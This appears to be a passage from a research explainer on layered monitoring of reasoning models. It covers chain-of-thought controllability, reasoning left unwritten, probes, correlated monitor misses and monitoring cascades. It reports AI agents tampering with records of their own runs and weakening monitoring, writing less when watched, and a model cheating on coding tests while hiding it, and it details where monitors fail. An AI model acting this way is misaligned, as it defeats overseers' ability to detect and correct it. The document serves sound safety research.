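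- Test it on hint types that were absent from training. A probe trained on professors' opinions might learn how the model responds to professors. Training on professors and metadata tags, then testing on grading keys, would show whether it has learned anything broader. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each type, so their scores don't answer this.

- Shuffle the labels, retrain the probe many times and compare the scores. With few examples and dozens of layers to choose from, the best layer can look good by luck. Angdembay and colleagues' probe for Llama's right answers had an AUROC of 0.759 but failed this test, because only 26 of the responses were unfaithful. Passing doesn't rule out shortcuts, since shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and a shortcut such as question difficulty.

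- Train a classifier on word counts from the same text. It takes little computation, and if it matches the probe, the result is no evidence for a third tier.

- Fine-tune a language model on the same text and labels. It can learn to spot contradictions that word counts miss, as Ferreira and colleagues' text monitor probably did on arithmetic, where it matched their probe.

- Set the threshold on ordinary traffic and report recall there. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs when the alarm went off on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. Agents take many turns, so even the 2% setting could flag many harmless runs.

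- Change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes more than it does with a random direction. A signal that plays no part in the behaviour may be linked to it only in the training data. In Tiwari and colleagues' truthfulness test, only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were among the 100 that most affected the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, although small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect on the answers. Angdembay and colleagues got a mixed result for Llama's wrong answers: a large push towards "unfaithful" changed 22% of answers, against 8% for a random direction, but an equal push the other way changed 16%, against 20%.

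## How much reasoning newer models leave unwritten

A company needs a reliable probe more when less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, and newer models can leave more of it out. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined five sources of evidence about a model, including the three that Young's tiers use. Drawing on 25 interviews with experts in AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, it concluded that current oversight relies on conditions that are likely to deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. AISI's December follow-up, by Taylor and colleagues, found that much of this deterioration had begun.

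Two of a model's abilities matter most for a monitor that reads its thinking tokens. *Unwritten reasoning* is the ability to solve problems without writing any steps, and *controllability* is the ability to follow instructions about what the thinking text contains. A model that is strong in both needs to write down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it does write.

### Forty-minute problems without any working

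Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives both figures and stresses that they are estimates of difficulty.

To produce a rating like this, researchers estimate how long each problem takes a person and record which problems the model gets right when it has to answer immediately. They usually fit a curve of success rate against human time, then report the *time horizon*, the human time at which the model's success rate is 50%.

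*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) does this for Astra on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and coding. Its results fit the curve

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the time horizon and $s$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The first fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes with $s=0.276$. That is hard to believe, because the same curve implies that Astra would instantly solve about 31% of tasks that take a person 48 hours. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the task sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it fails.

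The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes. A commenter objected that the assumption doesn't come from the data, and the researchers replied that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles. The estimate depends heavily on how many sets are added. With one set it is over an hour, and with twenty it is between 13 and 28 minutes, depending on how long the added tasks are. The researchers' final estimate is 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

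That agrees with AISI's first estimate for Astra, 30 minutes on mathematics alone. AISI warned in OpenAI's system card that this estimate might be too high if some of the test problems had been in Astra's training data.

The horizon for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, is 3 minutes on this wider suite, but its uncertainty runs from under 1 minute to 62, which covers nearly all of Astra's range. Scores on the same tasks are better evidence of a change. These are the shares that each model got right without any thinking tokens:

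| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 task sets. Astra had a different system prompt, which made it better at answering without reasoning, so the comparison may slightly overstate its relative ability.

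The look-up result is the most direct evidence about consecutive steps. Each item specifies the next one to look up, and Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. Many of the questions in Young's hint test came from GPQA Diamond. A model that can answer 89% of such questions with no written reasoning has little need to write anything about a hint, so if it didn't mention one, we could infer even less than we can from the same omission by Young's twelve models.

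A 40-minute rating describes how long a problem takes a person, not how much hidden thought Astra puts into it. A model may solve the problem by recognising a familiar type. The gains also vary by task. Astra's horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours across the 16 task sets that gave a usable figure, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes. This median understates Astra's overall horizon because it leaves out the tasks Astra had mastered, but it is still a good reason not to apply the mathematics rating to planning or deception.

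Readers of the estimate disagree about how much planning this allows. One argued that even 4 minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors, provided the companies are competent, but was still worried by the trend. Both could be right, since making a bad decision can take much less reasoning than carrying it out.

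The same suite also shows what a monitor would lose if the written reasoning disappeared. In two of its tasks the tested model is itself the monitor and has to detect sabotage by an agent. With the agent's reasoning and actions, both GPT-5.5 and Astra caught 99% of the sabotage at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. With the actions alone, GPT-5.5 caught 56% and Astra 54%. Astra was far better than GPT-5.5 at most other tasks, but that didn't make up for the missing text. (Neither monitor was allowed to think before answering, and both might have done better if they had been.)

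### Control over what the thinking says

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models rarely follow instructions about their thinking text. The researchers took over 13,000 tasks from science, coding and other benchmarks and added such an instruction to each, for example to think only in lowercase letters. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction in their thinking in 0.1% to 15.4% of responses, depending on the model.

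The models understood the instruction. They often noted in their thinking that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their thinking raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that thought for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. The controllability score of one 7-billion-weight OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten during mathematics training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and promised to report it for future models.

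Six months later the reassurance had largely gone. The Astra system card compares thinking texts of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Thinking texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Matching the lengths makes sense because control gets harder as the text grows. But it also hides part of the difference, since Astra tends to write less.

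AISI used a different test, which required models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. For now, monitors are therefore harder to evade on tasks that require long reasoning.

### What changes these abilities

OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle looked for the causes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both this study and the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the 2025 paper included a request that developers report losses of this kind.

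| Stage or choice | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | More unwritten reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | More unwritten reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase controllability |

The study measures pretraining by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing their reasoning down. This is the most awkward of the four results for monitoring, because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, and developers can't give up a better base model as easily as they can reject an architecture.

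A model's architecture limits how many steps it can take between tokens. An 80-layer network that ran its activations through half of the layers a second time could take 120 steps instead of 80, with nothing extra for a monitor to read. Models that reason in continuous states write no thinking tokens at all.

The result for reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March, when controllability fell during training. The earlier result came from a single small model trained only on mathematics problems, and the new one shows only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. A developer can't assume that training will raise or lower it without measuring the change.

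OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their thinking as they become more intelligent. This deserves to be taken seriously because OpenAI treats monitorability as one of the main supports of its own safety cases.

### An ability on request and a habit in use

OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that *can* solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning whenever it has the chance. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, where a model must write out its reasoning to do a task, and propensity, where it tends to do so anyway. Unwritten reasoning reduces the number of tasks for which a model must write, but researchers measured the time horizon in runs where they forbade writing, so it doesn't show what a model does when it has the choice.

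Controllability tests have the same gap. Testers ask the model to change its thinking, but the concern for monitoring is a model that does so unasked, to hide something. 凤凰网 notes that AISI limits its finding to explicit instructions and gives no figure for how common such omissions are in ordinary use. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can behave differently with and without such instructions. It generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to, according to a Google DeepMind report that *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites.

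The proxies can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's instructions cover only a few kinds of control, and a model that can't stick to lowercase might still easily leave out one embarrassing fact. Low controllability doesn't protect against an omission that takes no effort, such as failing to mention the professor in the planet question. It also wouldn't help if a developer trained the thinking directly to look harmless.

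Measuring how much reasoning models habitually leave unwritten is difficult because they increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its thinking that the evaluators were reading it. A model that thinks candidly in such a run may not do so elsewhere. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. Nobody had asked them to write less, so this is closer to a habit than anything in the controllability tests. Writing less also removes some of the benefit that monitors get from longer thinking.

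Still, in at least one case the proxies were correlated with what they are meant to measure. Astra leaves more reasoning unwritten and has more control than Sol, and OpenAI reports that Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its thinking. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how strong the link is.

### Evidence on the other side

The thinking stayed readable in some cases of real misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning was transparent in these cases and that the evaluator METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. This is encouraging, though investigators are most likely to miss cases where the thinking is unreadable.

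Astra also seems unable to hide reasoning that it has to write. The system card describes tests in which Astra had to solve a second mathematics problem unrelated to its main task without alerting the monitor. It solved the problems, but a monitor that read everything and looked for unrelated mathematics detected them every time. This was easier than ordinary monitoring because the monitor was looking for something specific. AISI likewise considers monitoring still useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

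Reinforcement learning can also make thinking more informative, as it did early in the two OpenAI training runs that Guan and colleagues examined. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability can rise as a side effect of training models on problems with checkable answers. The gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard, and longer training contexts could reduce them even as performance improved. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder test problems. These limits matter because companies are training models on ever harder problems and longer tasks.

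In that study, however, more monitorable models attended more to the prompt while thinking and answering, but often less to the thinking while answering. Their thinking text may have become a better guide to the answer without the answer depending on it more.

### Rewarding thinking that predicts the output

If training can weaken monitorability, it may also be able to strengthen it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues reward a model when its written thinking helps predict its output. They train without a monitor and don't tell the model which behaviour a monitor will look for, so it has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

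The quantity they try to increase is the *conditional mutual information* between the thinking $Z$ and the output $O$, given the prompt $X$. It measures how much reading the thinking reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt. To estimate it, they sample $n$ responses to the same prompt and ask how much more likely each output is after its own thinking than after the average of all $n$ thinking texts:

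$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens.

Suppose one of four responses to the planet question answers D, and the model gives D a probability of 0.9 after the thinking in that response and 0.1 after the thinking in each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)\approx 1.10$. If the thinking were so vague that D had a probability of 0.3 after all four responses' thinking, the reward would be 0.

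The training has two safeguards. The first caps rewards at the 75th percentile of each group, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest thinking clearer and has to improve the rest. The second penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given thinking text. Without this penalty, the model could learn a private code that is highly informative to it but useless to a reader, such as always mentioning Neptune's winds before answering B.

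#### Repairing damaged models

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on models whose thinking had become less useful to a monitor. One, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it from a monitor. Another, based on GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown, then played a customer-support agent that denied product defects.

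| Model | Stage | Responses that cheat or deny | Share of these caught by a text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Before | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Coding | After | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | Before | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer support | After | 24.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of responses with undetected misbehaviour, which fell from 85% to 17% for coding and from 34% to under 2% for customer support. The coding monitor's false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

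In the coding case, most of the improvement came from less cheating rather than better detection. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4%, the undetected share would have dropped to 26%. Anwar and colleagues call this *replacement*, meaning that the model changes both its thinking and its behaviour. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but its thinking exposes it. Replacement is welcome, but it is easier when the model already knows how to write correct code.

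Longer text doesn't explain these results. A coding model rewarded simply for writing more reached about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

The third damaged model was a GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to keep its thinking short. A language model rated how complete and readable the thinking was on a scale from 0 to 4, and shortening had lowered the average on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On AIME mathematics problems, which the new training didn't include, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Rewarding length alone was competitive with the new training here.

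#### What it did for text monitors and probes

Anwar and colleagues also trained an undamaged 7-billion-weight model and repeated Chan and colleagues' test, in which a monitor predicts from partial thinking whether the reply will be safe. This table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe replies that a monitor classifies correctly. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Test set | Text monitor before | Text monitor after | Probe before | Probe after |
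|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The text monitor is a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and a smaller OpenAI model also improved on all three sets. The probe stayed ahead on every set, though its lead fell from about 4–8 points before training to 4–6 after. Clearer thinking therefore made both the second and third tiers more accurate and slightly narrowed the gap between them. The probe reads activations at the end of the partial thinking, so it benefits when the earlier text commits the model to a course.

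The gains are less uniform on other measures. On StrongREJECT, the probe's F1 for *unsafe* replies fell from at least 64.0 to 59.0. Unsafe replies had become rarer, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector, but a company using the probe to raise alarms would still notice the difference.

Anwar and colleagues cut the thinking short and found that these improvements also didn't come from it having more effect on the answer. The trained model was less likely to plan to comply with a harmful request and then give a safe reply, so its plans misled the monitor less. In a separate test on ethical judgements, with a cue that favoured one answer, the share of thinking texts with at least one passage that affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%. This is weak evidence that the thinking had more effect, because the error ranges overlap and the texts had more than doubled in length.

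Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful rise in controllability on GPQA after adjusting for length. This matters because a method that taught models to control their thinking could backfire. They leave open whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that actively tries to evade monitoring.

For hints, the objective has a more basic limitation. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, the earlier paper that introduced it, proves that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. In the planet example, the reward is 1.10 whether the thinking argues for D from Neptune's winds or cites the professor's opinion, as long as both make D equally likely. And if the professor's opinion sways the model every time, D has the same high probability after all four thinking texts, so the reward is close to 0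 whether or not they mention him.

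## Calculating what three tiers catch together

Suppose a company runs all three monitors and treats a response as suspect if any of them raises an alarm. A bad response then gets through only if every monitor misses it, so the combined recall is

$$R=1-P(\text{every tier misses}).$$

Multiplying the miss rates to get this probability assumes that the tiers miss cases independently. In Young's study, 67.2% of the answers and 12.2% of the thinking texts had no hint words. If a probe missed half of the cases, the product would be 0.672 × 0.122 × 0.5, or about 4%, for a combined recall of 96%.

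That calculation assumes the misses are independent, so a miss by one monitor makes a miss by another no more likely. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the answer monitor and the probe miss everything the thinking monitor misses, and combined recall is only 87.8%, the same as the thinking monitor alone.

False alarms add up as well. Three monitors that each flag 1% of harmless responses together flag $1-0.99^3$, or 2.97%, if their mistakes are independent. They flag fewer if they make the same mistakes, so overlap reduces false alarms as well as recall. Combining separately measured rates can give a poor estimate for the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined the separate rates of seven safeguards for a chat model and got a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system's rate was 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt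 that later ones receive, which separate tests can't capture.

A fair comparison also keeps the total false-positive rate fixed, because any monitor can catch more with a looser threshold. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this for a guard model, a classifier that screens for unsafe text. At a total false-positive rate of 1%, the guard model alone had an average recall of 38.8%, and an ensemble of guard models had 37.0%. Adding a perplexity-based detector of unusual text raised the guard model's recall to 43.1%. At 2%, the guard model and another detector of unusual cases reached 56.3%, but adding the perplexity detector to that pair lowered recall to 50.2%. A third monitor can therefore make a system worse if its false alarms mean the others need stricter thresholds.

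### Testing independence on Young's table

Young calculated how many responses would fall into each group if hint words appeared independently in the two texts:

| Hint words in thinking | Hint words in answer | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,028 | 3,402 |
| Yes | No | 6,194 | 5,820 |
| No | Yes | 422 | 48 |
| No | No | 862 | 1,236 |

If hint words appeared in the thinking and the answer independently, 862 responses would have none in either text. Young observed 1,236, which is 43% more. Of the 1,284 responses that a search of the thinking would miss, a search of the answers would catch a third under independence, but it actually catches 4%.

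Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two monitors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses:

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

For Young's two texts, $\rho$ is about 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.26 that their unequal miss rates allow. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a small overlap. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5, miss 5.5% of cases together, while two uncorrelated monitors that each miss 40% miss 16% together.

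Some of the overlap could come from combining twelve very different models, but it also appears within single models. For Seed-1.6-Flash, the published percentages imply that 28% of influenced responses would mention the influence in neither the thinking tokens nor the answer text if omissions in the two were independent. The observed share is 38%. For DeepSeek-R1, the expected share is about 1% and the observed share is about 4%.

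Young's method could also have produced part of the excess of 374 silent responses. Young searched both texts for the same words, so a poor word list would miss mentions of the hint in both. This may have happened with the unauthorised-access hint, whose list left out "answer key". The excess is therefore good evidence that the two searches tend to fail on the same responses, but weaker evidence that the two texts tend to omit the hint together.

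### Which monitors miss the same cases

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked. One monitor was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
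|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Using judges from different companies didn't make their misses independent. The rules did much better in combination, although Yang claims only that the test detected no correlation. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for, and a monitor that misses half of the cases adds little even if its misses are independent.

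To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent monitors a pair is worth:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln\sqrt{m_1m_2}}.$$

The two judges in the table count as 1.32 independent monitors, and the rules and the judge count as 2.06. Young's answer and thinking searches count as 1.71, but this overstates their independence. Their miss rates are so unequal that the formula would give 1.68 even if they overlapped completely. On a scale from complete overlap (0) to independence (1), they score about 0.1, near the bottom of the range for Yang's pairs of judges.

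Nobody has made the same measurement for a probe and the two text monitors on Young's responses. A probe works differently from a text monitor, so it may catch responses that the text monitors miss. Angdembay and colleagues found almost uncorrelated scores for a probe and a language model, but only on 144 responses.

Yang's results also suggest how to choose a probe. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the actions that three judges had all missed. A probe could likewise improve its average score without catching any more of the responses that the text monitors miss. Developers should therefore compare probes by their recall on responses that the text monitors have passed.

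### An illustration with a million responses

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model writes a million responses, and a hint changes 1,000 of them. At the rate in Young's study, the answer text and thinking tokens together reveal 882 of those. A probe with an assumed recall of 50% on the remaining 118 finds 59 more, which raises the total to 941.

The probe also scores the 999,000 harmless responses. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises about 9,990 false alarms, or 169 for every residual case it finds. At 0.1%, it raises about 999, or 17 per residual case found.

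The ratio depends heavily on how common influence is:

| Influenced responses per million | Residual cases | Found by the probe | False alarms at 1% | False alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 6 | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 59 | 9,990 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 1,180 | 590 | 9,900 | 990 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than a third of these alarms are correct if 10,000 responses were influenced, but fewer than 1 in 100 are correct if only 100 were. Young's hint test can't show which row is realistic, because a hint was deliberately added to every prompt that counted.

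The 50% recall for the probe in the table's last column is optimistic, since the threshold there is stricter. The probe in *AgentDecept* lost two-thirds of its recall when its false-positive rate went from 2% to 1%. If recall fell to 20% at the 0.1% setting, the probe would find about 24 of the 118 cases, with 42 false alarms for each case found.

How many cases the probe catches also depends on the model. About 38% of Seed-1.6-Flash's influenced responses were silent in both texts, so the same probe would find 190 of these per 1,000 influenced responses. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share was about 0.5%, so the probe would find two or three. The number of false alarms would be the same for both models.

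Whether adding a second monitor is worthwhile depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through an example in which a customer-service system sometimes addresses a reply to the wrong person. A missed error costs $50, and checking a correct draft costs $0.42. When 2% of queries have errors, a single monitor is the cheapest option. At 20%, it is cheaper to add a second monitor and flag a draft if either raises an alarm.

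At those prices, the 59 residual cases in the main illustration are worth $2,950. The probe loses money if it raises 9,990 false alarms, which cost $4,196 to check, but not if it raises 999, which cost $420. It breaks even when about one alarm in 120 is correct. These sums assume that a check reveals whether the alarm was correct, which is much harder to determine when the alarm is about a hint's influence than when it is about a wrong name.

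### Why a text reader can't confirm these alarms

A common way to handle false alarms is to have a language model check each response that a probe flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites several systems that detect misuse this way. The check works because a request for help with something dangerous is usually visible in the text.

In a residual case, the text contains no evidence of a hint for the reader to find. If the reader wrongly reports evidence in 1% of the texts that contain none, it confirms about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one of the 59 correct ones. Checking therefore removes 99% of both, so the remaining alarms are no more likely to be correct than before.

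The reader would have discarded almost everything the third tier was meant to find, but a company that measured only false alarms would think the reader had greatly improved the system.

A better text reader could still help by catching answers that contradict their own reasoning, as Ferreira and colleagues' monitor did. But it should examine every response as part of the second tier, and a probe's alarm should stand even if the reader finds nothing.

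### Rerunning without the suspected cue

The most direct check is to remove the suspected cue and rerun the prompt, as researchers do in a hint test. One rerun is enough only if the model answers consistently. Otherwise, the company has to compare how often the model gives that answer with and without the cue, which can't show whether the cue changed any particular response.

If the professor's opinion raised the share of D answers from 20% to 80%, about ten runs with the opinion and ten without would usually be enough to detect the effect. If it raised the share only from 20% to 30%, a standard test would need about 230 of each to detect it four times out of five. Bürger and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 responses for each condition. Running 2,000 with a cue and 2,000 without for each of the roughly 10,000 alarms in the illustration would take 40 million runs, 40 times the original traffic.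 Ten of each would take 200,000 runs.

At the usual 5% error rate, the test would also wrongly confirm about 500 of the 9,990 false alarms, alongside at most 59 correct ones. A stricter test would confirm fewer false alarms but need more runs.

The rerun has to delete the cue and regenerate the thinking as well as the answer. Regenerating only the answer would take less compute, but the cue may already have shaped the thinking. Bürger and colleagues tested this on their medical cases by adding a fact about the patient after the model had done its thinking without it. Adding the patient's sex at that point had only about 7% of its full effect on the diagnosis, and adding a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, had 14%.

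Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found the same thing with a different method. They took 40 responses in which a 14-billion-parameter model followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They cut the thinking off after each sentence in turn, put the text before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the original thinking they kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

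So the influence passes through the text even though no reader could identify its source. Zaman and Srivastava likewise found that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still affect the answer, partly by making the other options less likely.

#### When nobody knows which cue to remove

A rerun requires a suspected feature to test, which a company often lacks in ordinary use. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such features. A language model reads a small sample of inputs and suggests features that might affect decisions. The system then creates pairs of inputs with and without each feature, looks for decisions that change, and discards features that the tested model often cites as a reason. Stopping tests early when a result was already clear, or unlikely to become clear, saved about a third of the model calls.

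On 2,500 loan applications, the system found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The system is good for discovering an influence that occurs throughout a company's traffic, but it can't confirm an alarm about one response, because a 3.7-point effect is detectable only across many cases.

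### Resampling, intervention and human review

*Resampling* runs the same prompt several times, with the cue still in place, and checks whether the answers agree. It works without a suspected cue, but it measures consistency rather than the cue's influence. If the professor sways the model every time, all the answers will be D, and the model will look reliable.

Sampled answers often agree even when there is no hint. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were essentially the same, so disagreement between samples couldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

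A probe can help in these cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on financial questions. Among answers that were the same in all eight samples, a linear probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68–0.77, compared with 0.55–0.63 for the best output-based measure. This is a reason to run a probe as well as resampling, but it doesn't provide a way to confirm the probe's alarms. The probe's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another.

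*Intervening on activations* means removing or reversing the signal the probe detected and checking whether the answer changes. This could work even when the cue is unknown, and a changed answer would be evidence about that particular response. An unchanged answer would mean less, since a direction that detects a property well may steer it poorly. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest steering as a next step but haven't tested it, so there is no evidence yet that it can confirm a hint's influence.

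*Human review* has the same blind spot as a text reader if the reviewer sees only the text. Checking about 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would also take more than 800 hours. Reviewers are much more useful when they can check the answer itself. Anyone can look up how long Neptune takes to rotate and reject a wrong answer without knowing why the model gave it. In *Confidently Wrong*, reviewing the 20% of one model's answers that the probe ranked as most doubtful would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. Checking the answer doesn't help when the influenced answer is a matter of judgement, such as whether to approve a loan.

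Referring a case to human review shouldn't count as catching it. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they don't. Counting referrals as caught changed five of Yang's conclusions, always in favour of the judge that referred the most cases.

For the remaining cases, rerunning without the cue is the best of these options when it is obvious which cue to suspect and the effect is large. When it isn't obvious, a company can check the answer, restrict what the model is allowed to do, or leave the alarm unresolved.

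### Flagging every mismatch

Young proposes a simpler rule that flags any response whose thinking and answer differ, without needing a probe. If "differ" means that hint words appear in only one of them, the rule would flag 5,868 of the 10,506 influenced responses, or 55.9%.

The rule wouldn't flag the 1,236 silent responses, because two texts that both omit the hint don't differ. It also wouldn't catch anything the first two tiers miss, because every response it flags has hint words in at least one text. At most, it could help a company decide which existing alarms to examine first.

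Young sees the mismatches as a sign of omitted reasoning and stresses that 121 responses mention the hint only in the thinking for every one that mentions it only in the answer. If mentions in the thinking and the answer were independent, the ratio would be about 15 to 1, but there would be 6,616 mismatches, more than the 5,868 observed. Mismatches are common mainly because most thinking traces mention the hint and most answers, which are often a single letter, don't.

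The rule's false-positive rate is unknown, because Young left out the 25,350 hinted runs in which the model didn't follow the hint. If the model discussed the hint, rejected it and answered with a bare letter in half of those runs, the rule would raise 12,675 false alarms, more than twice the number of correct ones, even though every prompt in the test contained a hint.

### Running everything or running in sequence

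Liu gives the expected cost per case of a three-stage cascade as

$$C=c_1+\beta_1c_2+\beta_1\beta_2c_3,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of monitor $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the share of cases that it passes on. This can't exceed $c_1+c_2+c_3$, the cost of running all three on everything.

How much a cascade saves depends on which responses the earlier monitors keep from reaching the later ones. If they stop only the responses they flag, and a flag from any one monitor is enough, the cascade flags exactly the same responses as running all three monitors on everything. It also saves almost nothing, because the vast majority of responses are harmless and go through every stage. The cascade saves a lot only if an early monitor can clear responses, and then the later monitors never check the harmful ones it cleared by mistake.

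Young lists the tiers as answer, thinking and activations, but they aren't in order of how much computation they take. A probe takes so little that there is little reason to run it last.

The table continues the example of 1,000 influenced responses in a million. It assumes that the text monitor flags 1% of harmless responses and that the two monitors' false alarms are independent. In the last row, a probe with a low threshold sends 90% of influenced responses and 20% of harmless ones to the text monitor, which makes the final decision.

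| Arrangement | Influenced responses found | False alarms | Texts the language model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor on everything | 882 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Text monitor and probe on everything, any alarm counts | 941 | 19,880 | 1,000,000 |
| Probe first, then text monitor | 794 | 1,998 | 200,700 |

The cascade in the last row cuts both the reading and the false alarms by 80%, but misses 88 responses that the text monitor would have caught. Many companies would accept that tradeoff. However, the cascade finds none of the 118 residual cases, even though it uses both a probe and a text monitor.

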